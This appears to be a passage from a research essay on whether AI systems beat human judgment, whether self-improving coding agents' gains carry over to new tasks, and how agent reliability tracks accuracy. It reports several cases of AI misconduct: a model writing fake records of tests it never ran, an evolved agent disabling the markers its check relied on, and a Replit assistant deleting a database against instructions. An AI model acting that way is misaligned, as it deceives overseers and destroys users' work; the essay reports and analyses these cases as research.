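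Bail hearings do include Meehl's "broken leg" cases, in which a fact the algorithm lacks should change the prediction, and some judges can recognise them. Banning overrides would therefore lose the best judges' corrections, but letting every judge override freely would, on these figures, increase misconduct overall. A court could let only its better judges overrule the algorithm, but it would need good records to identify them, because experience doesn't predict which judges they are.

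### People and AI together

The same pattern appears well beyond the courts. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, which would put a typical combination at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

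Combinations of people and AI usually do better than people working without AI, so it is wrong to report, as some people do, that combinations do worse than either partner alone. AI is therefore likely to help someone who would otherwise decide unaided, but if a company could let the AI decide alone, adding a person may make the decisions worse.

How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People who were good at the task could apparently tell when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across the experiments, with gains over the better partner alone when people were more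 accurate and losses when the AI was. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

Overruling an AI on yes-or-no questions raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases, which helps explain the losses. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 such decisions right, and a reviewer overrules it 20 times. She corrects 8 of its 10 mistakes but replaces 12 right answers with wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. If the AI improves to 99%, she has only one mistake to find among 100 answers, and overruling one correct answer would cancel the benefit of finding it.

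Weston and Foerster propose that people should stay involved at every step of AI research. Human involvement may make the work safer, but the record of human review gives little reason to assume that it will also make individual decisions more accurate once the AI outperforms its reviewers. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate the widespread use of chatbots, though. A system that can explain its reasoning and answer questions might be easier to correct, but it might also be better at persuading reviewers to drop correct objections.

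### Language models as judges

Most of the evidence on human accuracy comes from comparisons with formulas and small statistical models, but newer studies have begun to give language models the tasks of professionals. In 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a mock war-crimes appeal that an earlier experiment had given to American federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side the precedent favoured. The judges had responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, whereas GPT-4o responded to precedent and hardly at all to sympathy, much as law students had.

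If good judging means following precedent, GPT-4o did better than the judges. But an experienced judge might reply that the law leaves room for mercy and that knowing when to use it is part of her job. No later event will show who was right, whereas in a bail case a missed court date does. The experiment therefore extends the evidence on consistency to a new kind of machine and a much less structured task, but it doesn't measure accuracy. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

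Meehl's simple formulas beat experts because they gave the same answer to the same facts every time. A language model can give different answers on different runs, or when someone rewords the question, so it doesn't automatically share this advantage.

### How high the bar is

Formulas often beat people on repeated decisions with recorded facts and an agreed outcome. People combine facts inconsistently, and most of them do not improve on a decent formula by overruling it. None of the formulas that beat them was self-improving, and the one that matched COMPAS used only two facts. A clerk with a table could often exceed the accuracy of human judgment on such tasks in 1954, so it is not a new achievement when a self-improving system does the same.

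A system that is more accurate than people may still be wrong often. The best model in Lin's version of the Florida experiment beat people with 68% accuracy, but it still misjudged about one defendant in three. Whether that is good enough to act on depends on what happens to the defendants it misjudges, which comparisons with human accuracy don't address.

These studies give much less evidence that people are worse than algorithms at the preparation a formula needs, such as choosing what to predict, because people did that work in all of them. New York's judges look worse than an algorithm at predicting missed court dates, but legislators chose what the judges should predict, and a more accurate prediction would not have shown them whether they had chosen correctly.

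## Whether a system's improvements to its own code carry over to new tasks

Unlike the formulas that predicted better than judges and clinicians, a coding agent can change itself, because its scaffold is software it can edit. If the edited agent solves more programming tasks, it has become more accurate by a standard that a computer can check. But an edit may help only with the tasks used to develop it, and no one can tell from a score on those tasks whether it does.

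### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the proof and tested the changes instead. Their system, the DGM, started with one simple coding agent that could run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. The language model inside the agent never changed, so any improvement had to come from the scaffold.

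The DGM keeps an archive of every working agent it has produced, and each cycle starts by choosing a parent from it. An agent's chance of being the parent is proportional to

w = s/(1 + n), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))).

Here α is the share of tasks the agent has solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the DGM is nearly three times as likely to choose it. This weighting keeps the search from returning to the same few high scorers.

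Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, chooses what to fix. It reads the parent's code, the record of a task the parent failed, the attempted solution and the benchmark's private tests. It then describes one general improvement, and the parent makes that change to its own code. Since o1 sees the tests, it could in principle pass on the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

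The new agent then attempts 10 tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents attempt 200 in total. The DGM keeps any child that runs and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. About half of the children qualified, and two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

### What the DGM gained

After 80 cycles, the DGM's best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real faults in open-source Python projects, up from 20.0%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made the same changes, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best. On SWE-bench, the best agent did about as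 well as a leading human-designed open-source agent. This comparison is between two scaffolds, so it doesn't show how either would do against a human programmer.

Some evidence suggests that the process was recursive, with better agents also making better edits. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every edit, the best score was 39.0%, and 32.5% of the children could edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. But the DGM could not change its archive or its rule for choosing parents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, which makes the experiment difficult to repeat.

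Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished agents on tasks they had not evolved on. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, where the starting agent scored 14.2%. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. The gains varied more when the language model was changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent 19.0%, but on Polyglot the Polyglot agent solved 36.8% and the starting agent 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence of general skill. Scores rose in every test, but the gains ranged from about 1 point to 40, so the average is of little use for predicting the gain with a new model or benchmark.

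### An agent that got round the measure

In another experiment, the researchers used the DGM to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During long sessions, the model sometimes wrote a convincing record of passing tests that it had not run. To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating tool use.

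One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 with only two edits in its lineage. It had stopped logging the markers that the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the model could still invent results without being detected. Another agent scored 1.67 by reducing invented results without tampering with the check. Choosing between them by score would have kept the wrong agent. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they say this kind of gaming happened more often when the code was visible.

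### Why the winner's score is too high

Even if no agent games a test, picking the one with the highest score tends to overstate its ability, because the winner has usually been lucky as well as good. Suppose 20 agents each have a 60% chance of solving any given task. On a test of 60 tasks, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and the best of the 20 would score about 72% on average. On 60 new tasks, that agent would average 60%. A longer test reduces the problem. With 600 tasks, the best score would average about 64%.

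Running the winning version again on the same tasks removes the luck from its score, but it doesn't show whether the edits help only on those tasks. If a quarter of the tasks come from one project whose tests need an unusual command, an agent with that command written into its instructions will score higher on every rerun but do no better on other projects.

The DGM's Polyglot results seem to show some of this bias. The starting agent scored about 14% on both the 50 tasks that guided its evolution and the full set of 225, but the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 and 30.7% on the full set. If the best agent solved the same 19 of the 50 tasks in both evaluations, it solved about 29% of the other 175, a gain of about 14 points compared with 24 on the 50.

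If a bank tests 20 versions of a lending system on last year's applications, keeps the most accurate and advertises its score, the bank overstates how accurate the system will be on new applications. The system may still be the best of the 20 and better than the loan officers.

### Improving without task scores

A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), instead chooses which agents to develop based on the performance of their descendants, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains. If one agent solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants average 35%, and another solves 40% but its descendants average 55%, HGM puts more effort into the second. HGM takes these figures from test results, so it depends on task scores as much as the DGM does.

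Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried to improve coding agents without evaluations. In their system, ELITE (from "Explore-then-Integrate"), the model reads the agent's current code and proposes seven separate improvements, each naming a specific limitation and a way to fix it. The agent makes each change to a separate copy of the same parent, producing seven children with one new feature each.

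Simple programs then check that each child compiles, loads its tools and has changed only the files it may change. The agent reads a summary of all seven, then the full code of the one to three most promising and compatible ones, and writes a single new agent that combines their best features. This new agent has to pass a stricter check, including a short trial of its main functions. If it fails, the parent stays in place for the next round. ELITE runs for ten rounds and never receives information about how many programming tasks any of the new agents can solve.

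In one round, for example, one child reported whether a command had failed, but timed out when a command produced a lot of output. Another could read all the output but didn't report failures. The combined agent returned 100,000 lines and the correct failure code. A method that picks a single child would have lost one of these features.

### The November 2026 comparison

Ren and colleagues ran all three methods with the same starting agent and the same fixed language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM evolved on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems from larger codebases. The researchers then froze each final agent and tested it on those 60 tasks, on 50 from SWE-bench Verified and on 50 from Polyglot. They repeated the comparison with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

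| Agent | DeepSeek: Pro | DeepSeek: Verified | DeepSeek: Polyglot | Qwen: Pro | Qwen: Verified | Qwen: Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 33.3 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 48.3 | 54.0 | 58.0 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 61.3 |

With DeepSeek, the DGM and HGM gained 26.7 and 28.3 points on the Pro tasks they had evolved on, but their scores on the other two benchmarks, Verified and Polyglot, changed by at most 1.3 points in either direction. One task out of 50 is worth 2 points, so these changes are less than one task on average. ELITE gained almost as much on Pro, and also gained 9.3 points on Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot. An ELITE run cost about $8 and took about 5 hours, compared with $45 and 43 hours for the DGM.

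Each DeepSeek figure for the three methods is an average of three complete runs. Every ELITE run beat every run of the DGM and HGM on both of the other benchmarks, so the difference probably isn't due to one lucky run. The results call for some caution because the researchers were comparing their own method with its rivals, though several of them had also helped build HGM.

The contrast is much weaker with Qwen. HGM gained 15.0 points on Pro, and it also gained 6.0 on Verified and 8.0 on Polyglot, so evolving on task scores can produce improvements that transfer to other benchmarks. ELITE did better on both Verified and Polyglot, but its lead over HGM was only one or two tasks out of 50, and the DGM and HGM had a single run each.

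The large gains on Pro may be partly due to a low starting point. In one of the DeepSeek runs, ELITE's first successful round produced seven children with different edits, and six of them scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. It would be surprising if six different edits were each worth about 20 points. The starting agent may have had a weakness on Pro that most of the edits happened to reduce, or its score of 60.0% may have been unlucky. Either explanation would apply to every method's gain on Pro, and would help explain why even ELITE's gain shrank so much on the other benchmarks.

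### Was it the missing scores?

ELITE never saw the Pro scores, so it couldn't fit its edits to them. Ren and colleagues tested several altered versions of ELITE with DeepSeek, and the results suggest that not seeing the scores explains at most part of ELITE's better transfer.

| Version | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Keeps the child with the best Pro score | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
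| Keeps the child the model prefers after reading the code | 83.3 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| Combines features (full ELITE) | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| Combines features without validity checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

Choosing children by their Pro scores produced the highest Pro result but worse results than full ELITE on the other benchmarks, as expected from selection bias. But choosing one child without scores transferred no better. It gained 4 points on Verified and none on Polyglot, while choosing by score gained 6 on Verified and lost 2 on Polyglot. Full ELITE differed from both methods in combining features from several children. This combining may be why it transferred better, and the absence of scores may have made little difference.

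Each of these selection results comes from a single run, and results can vary a lot between runs. Another version, which picked a child by having the model compare the children in pairs, scored 72.0% on Verified but 46.0% on Polyglot, 18 points below the starting agent.

The validity checks mattered far more. Without them, ELITE ended up no better on Pro than the agent it started from, and much worse on the other two benchmarks. Yet in one full run, the first check rejected only 7 of 48 children, six of them wrongly. The stricter check rejected two of the seven combined agents, one for using its tools in the wrong order and the other for exceeding a limit on calls. Even so, a single bad edit can do lasting damage, because a broken agent also has to write the next edit.

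ELITE is therefore more consistent than its name suggests with the view that self-improvement needs a verifier. A computer checked that each agent worked, and the language model judged which features were useful, drawing on what it had already learned about programming. The model's knowledge of code is probably better than its knowledge of most other kinds of decision.

### Small samples and familiar tasks

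The 50 Verified tasks come from only two projects, Django and Sphinx, and ELITE's 9.3-point gain there amounts to fewer than five tasks. Repeating the evolution three times shows how much results vary between runs, but every run used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how the agents would do on a different 50. The Pro tasks cover 11 projects, but a quarter come from one, the email program Tutanota.

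The researchers' choices can also introduce selection bias. They tried four different numbers of children per round. Seven gave the best results on both of the other benchmarks, and they used seven in the main comparison. If they chose seven after seeing those results, the choice slightly favoured ELITE.

In a further experiment, ELITE did improve a stronger agent, which combined mini-swe-agent, an established open-source scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5. The agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on Verified and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. About half or more of the gain on Pro carried over to the other two benchmarks, but this was again one run on the same small sets of tasks.

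Papers on other methods that learn from task results also report gains on new tasks. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a method that looks for patterns of success and failure across a population of agents, and reports that the method keeps its advantage on tasks not used during evolution.

### Good agents have more to lose

An edit can also break things that used to work. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, write the overall change in accuracy as

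Δ = (1 − p)r − pq,

where p is the share of tasks the agent solved before the edit, r is the share of its former failures that it now solves, and q is the share of its former successes that it now fails. For an agent that starts at 20%, as the DGM did on SWE-bench, an edit helps overall if q is less than four times r. For one that starts at 73.2%, q has to be less than 0.37 times r. Rough edits that improve a weak agent can therefore make a strong one worse, and self-improvement gets harder as accuracy rises.

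Xia and colleagues applied Meta-Harness, an earlier method for improving scaffolds, to 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They tested the resulting scaffold on DeepSWE, a separate set of 113 programming tasks, where accuracy fell from 73.2% to 69.0%. With the new scaffold, the agent gained 12.7 points on tasks it had previously failed and lost 16.8 on tasks it had previously solved. Some of this is chance, since an unchanged agent also solves different tasks from one run to the next, but chance alone would tend to make the gains and losses equal.

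The paper's own method, TransHarness, gained about as much, 13.0 points, but lost only 9.7, and accuracy rose to 76.4%. It adds advice that appears only in particular situations, such as a reminder to recheck the requirements after the tests pass, and discards advice that would appear in nearly every run. With 25 or 50 practice tasks, TransHarness also made the agent worse on DeepSWE, and it began to help only with 75.

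A gain can also come from making more attempts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave an evolving scaffold and an unchanged one five tries each at 89 command-line tasks. With test results available to identify any successful try, the evolving scaffold solved 79.0% of tasks on average and the unchanged one 82.0%. Evolving a scaffold could still be worthwhile if it carried over to new tasks, because people could reuse it without evolving it again. But Wang and colleagues found limited generalisation when they tested their evolved scaffolds on held-out tasks from the same benchmark.

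Evolution did much better on long games, where the rules are unfamiliar and feedback is plentiful. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that players must work out for themselves, changing the scaffold for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80%. This kind of adaptation to a single task is useful, but it isn't evidence that improvements carry over to new tasks.

### When the tests are wrong

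All these scores depend on the benchmark's tests being correct. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had already filtered out the unsolvable tasks. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, ones that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Terminal-Bench, the source of Wang and colleagues' command-line tasks, has had faults too. They used version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in the previous version, including some whose instructions didn't match their tests.

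A faulty test does limited harm when it only compares two agents, since both face the same fault, but it does more harm when it guides self-improvement. If a test accepts only one wording of an error message, and that wording isn't in the instructions, selection will favour whichever edit happens to produce it. ELITE avoids this during evolution because it has no access to the test results, but its gain on Verified still depends on the tests there.

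### A test that would settle the point

The November comparison tested transfer only within programming. Ren and colleagues swapped the evolved scaffolds between DeepSeek and Qwen, and ELITE's came first or second on every benchmark, but neither model's weights changed. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports less encouraging results for evolved agents moved to new benchmarks. Seven of eight covered more tasks than their starting agents after a move between coding benchmarks, but seven of eight covered fewer after a move from banking tasks to a broader set of general ones.

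Ren's experiments lack a version of ELITE that both combines features and sees the task scores. Adding it would be the clearest way to test whether seeing scores hurts transfer to new tasks. Researchers could then compare four versions, with and without scores and with and without combining, all starting from the same agent. If seeing scores hurts transfer, both versions that see them should do worse on new tasks. If combining features helps, both versions that combine them should do better, whether or not they see scores.

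The final tasks would have to come from projects that played no part in the evolution, preferably ones written after the model's training ended, and some should come from outside programming. Researchers should look at the results only once. They would also need many more tasks. The agents that Xia and colleagues compared differed on about a fifth of tasks, and at that rate, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points requires roughly 600 tasks. Researchers should also test an unchanged agent with the same budget for repeated attempts.

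Ten runs of each version, with each finished agent tested on 600 programming tasks, would cost a few thousand dollars, less than one run of the original DGM on SWE-bench. This is based on the DGM's cost with DeepSeek, which was about $45 for 810 task evaluations and all the edits, or less than 6 cents per evaluation.

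## Whether reliability rises with accuracy

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold and then solves 80% of a benchmark instead of 70% has become more accurate. Its user may still not know whether it would solve the same task again, whether it can identify its wrong answers, or how much damage its failures cause. If consistency, error detection and the severity of failures all improved automatically with accuracy, a self-improving system would become reliable just by getting more tasks right.

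### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1. They say they settled the list before running any experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence it.

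The table shows the metrics and two OpenAI models' scores on simulated airline customer service. The scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| | Action types | Runs use the same mix of actions | 0.86 | 0.88 |
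| | Action order | Runs take actions in the same order | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| | Resources | Runs cost about the same in time and money | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy survives failing tools | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy survives changed formats and names | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy survives rewording of the request | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.73 | 0.89 |
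| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| | Brier | One minus the usual Brier score | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Few runs break a rule | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | Harm | Violations are mild when they happen | 0.38 | 0.40 |

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times, find the share of runs that succeed (p), and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails counts as 1, and one that succeeds half the time counts as 0. A decision-maker that has a 90% chance of being right on every task scores 0.8² = 0.64. One that always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and succeeds on the rest is also 90% accurate but scores 1, because p is 0 or 1 on every task. The scattered and patterned loan systems, which were equally accurate, would differ in this way.

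The score depends partly on accuracy. An agent with accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)², so one that is right 99% of the time scores at least 0.96. An agent that is right only 10% of the time scores at least 0.64, since failing at nearly everything is also consistent. Using few runs per task also inflates the score. With five runs, the random 90% decider would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64.

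### How the researchers tested the models

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26. The agents looked more predictable and safer on those 26 than on the full set, partly because a wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it is confident and correct.

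Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off the randomness in its output, though hardware rounding and server load still caused some variation. They also reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and had another model, GPT-4o, check the transcripts for broken rules.

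### What improved and what did not

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on the airline tasks rose from 60.3% to 79.5%. Ten of the twelve reliability scores rose too. Prompt robustness reached its maximum and calibration improved greatly, while outcome consistency rose by only about 0.03. Compliance fell by 0.01, which means little on 26 tasks. GPT-5.5 rarely broke a rule, but its violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

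Across all the models, calibration and compliance improved most clearly, as later models' confidence came closer to their actual success rates, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, and they broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time can still delete a company's database, as an assistant from the software company Replit did despite instructions not to.

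Consistency improved much less. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to take similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so assigning confidence at random scores 0.5. It matters most to someone who wants to check only the doubtful answers. On τ-bench it generally rose in newer models, but on GAIA it stayed flat or fell. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent solved 79.2% of the tasks but had a discrimination score of 0.57, the lowest of the 15 agents. A user who reviewed the answers it was least confident in would find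 hardly more mistakes than by choosing answers at random.

Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but on GAIA several lost accuracy when someone merely reworded the request. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite weakness in agents that handled rewording well but broke down when the task's structure changed. Its changes were more disruptive than new date formats. In one, an agent had to retrieve the description of a software fault from a simulated issue tracker instead of being given it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes covered only a small part of what agents encounter in use, so their high environment scores may mostly reflect an easy test.

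### How closely accuracy and reliability move together

More accurate agents tended to be more reliable overall. In the averages for both benchmarks in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability across the 15 agents is about 0.92. But agents with ten more points of accuracy scored only about 0.03 higher on reliability, on average. The relationship was weaker on GAIA, where an agent that solved 25.7% of the tasks had the same overall reliability, 0.82, as one that solved 76.2%. Some of the correlation comes from how reliability is measured, since a very accurate agent tends to get a better Brier score and can't have very low outcome consistency.

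Whether reliability "lags" accuracy depends partly on how one measures progress. From the least to the most reliable agent, the overall reliability score rises from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy rises much more, from 16.7% to 74.6%. Measured as distance from perfection, however, unreliability falls by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, and the error rate falls by 70%. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the gap is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

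The researchers also corrected an error in their preprint. Its formula gave zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, which understated consistency. The preprint reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, while the tracker's corrected averages run from 55% to 87% for a slightly larger set of models. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file they could open and from public websites, and blocked access to both for the final version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still no more reliable on GAIA than the models before them.

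By late November 2026, the tracker still covered the same 15 agents. It had no results for Claude Opus 4.8, which the team had not yet tested, or for later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it doesn't show whether the newest models follow the same pattern. The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. It did not test people on the same tasks, so it can't establish whether any of the models is more or less reliable than a person.

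An agent that is always right is also always consistent, so high enough accuracy would make reliability a side issue. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but say that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped mattering separately. They don't believe the trend will continue in a straight line, which would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

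### Small error rates in long tasks

Small error rates matter most when a job has many steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job about 37% of the time. To complete 99% of such jobs, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's performance on long tasks by its time horizon. It gives the model tasks that skilled people have also done, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR sometimes also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

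Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how the two are related. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon, H, is its half-life. The success rate on a task of length t is

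S(t) = 2^(−t/H), so t = H × log₂(1/S).

On this model, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, which completes jobs of two working days half the time, would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours (16 × 0.322). Its 99% horizon would be about 14 minutes (16 × 0.0145 hours).

Measured horizons at 80% success are shorter than the half-life model predicts. The model assumes a constant failure rate, which makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% one. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%. Earlier AI models also fell short of the prediction. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had horizons of 4 hours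 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, where the half-life model would predict 93 minutes.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has since given up the constant rate. He credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a slightly more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the scale and κ describes how the risk changes. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, the rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. A curve through Mythos Preview's two figures, taking the first as exactly 16 hours, has a κ of about 0.68. Extended to 99% success, it gives a horizon of about 2 minutes instead of 14. An S-shaped curve of the kind METR fits gives about 4 minutes. These are extrapolations, and METR says it has too few tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates.

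Agents may make most of their fatal mistakes early, for example by misunderstanding the request. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the same curve can arise when no individual task gets any safer as the agent goes on. If half of all tasks suit an agent so well that its half-life on them is 100 hours, and its half-life on the rest is 1 hour, then its 50% horizon across all tasks is about 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, nearly seven times shorter. The failure rate appears to fall with length because most of the long tasks the agent completes are ones that suit it.

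If the risk of failure falls during a task, a supervisor should watch the opening steps most closely. If instead some tasks suit the agent better than others, she should try to learn which ones do and not delegate the others. METR's curves can't show which explanation is right, but running the same task repeatedly and recording when each run fails can.

Hamilton also fitted the curve to people and got a κ of about 0.37. On that curve, a person with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would still finish about 20% of tasks ten times as long, compared with about 4% for an agent with the same horizon and a κ of 0.68. But the person's 80% horizon would be only about 45 minutes. The fit therefore suggests that people succeed more often on very long tasks, but not that they are more reliable on short ones. The human figures may also mix different kinds of task and people of different ability.

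METR reported a 50% horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Mythos Preview because 16 hours is at the edge of what its current tasks cover. It says measurements above that are unreliable with these tasks. If the true figure is higher, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is even wider.

The 80% horizon is rising quickly too. In METR's 2025 study, it doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference within the margin of error. By May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months. At that pace, it would grow from 3 hours to 16 in about ten months. Nobody has measured whether the 99% horizon doubles as fast, but if it does, it would reach 16 hours in roughly two years starting from the estimate of 14 minutes, or three years starting from the estimate of 2 minutes. The trend is a serious reason to doubt that today's failure rates are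 permanent, and it suggests that high reliability may arrive some years after a model first manages a task half the time.

### Superhuman programs with blind spots

Rabanser and colleagues tested ordinary variation but not deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for the cases a system gets wrong. Under such attacks, even excellent average performance can be a poor guide to the worst case, as it is in Go.

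In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human professional. They trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, rewarding it only for winning. The opponent won more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo was superhuman, yet it was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. It had learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo seems to have evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save the stones. People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help during play.

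KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself, so its usual opponent had the same weakness and never exploited it. More self-play made KataGo stronger on average but did not expose the weakness.

Some of the same researchers then tried to repair this weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Tom Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo on examples of the attack, alternated several rounds of attack and defence, and tried a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring. Learning from defeats is a form of self-improvement, but here it taught the program to resist particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness.

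People also have blind spots that con artists exploit. But loan officers differ, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next, whereas every bank that uses the same lending model is open to the same trick. An attacker with a copy of the model could also test millions of applications on it before submitting a real one.

### Dependable systems from fallible parts

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can be more dependable than its components if it uses several copies of each and follows the majority. If five decision-makers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 99.1% of the time. By this reasoning, a language model doesn't need to be reliable by itself, because its developers can build a reliable system around it.

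Checking each step also improves reliability. An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes a 100-step job 37% of the time. If a checker catches nine out of ten errors, raises no false alarms, and has the agent retry each caught step once, only about 0.11% of steps remain wrong, and the agent completes 90% of the jobs. The agent's error rate on first attempts is unchanged, so a system can become much more reliable without any improvement in the model.

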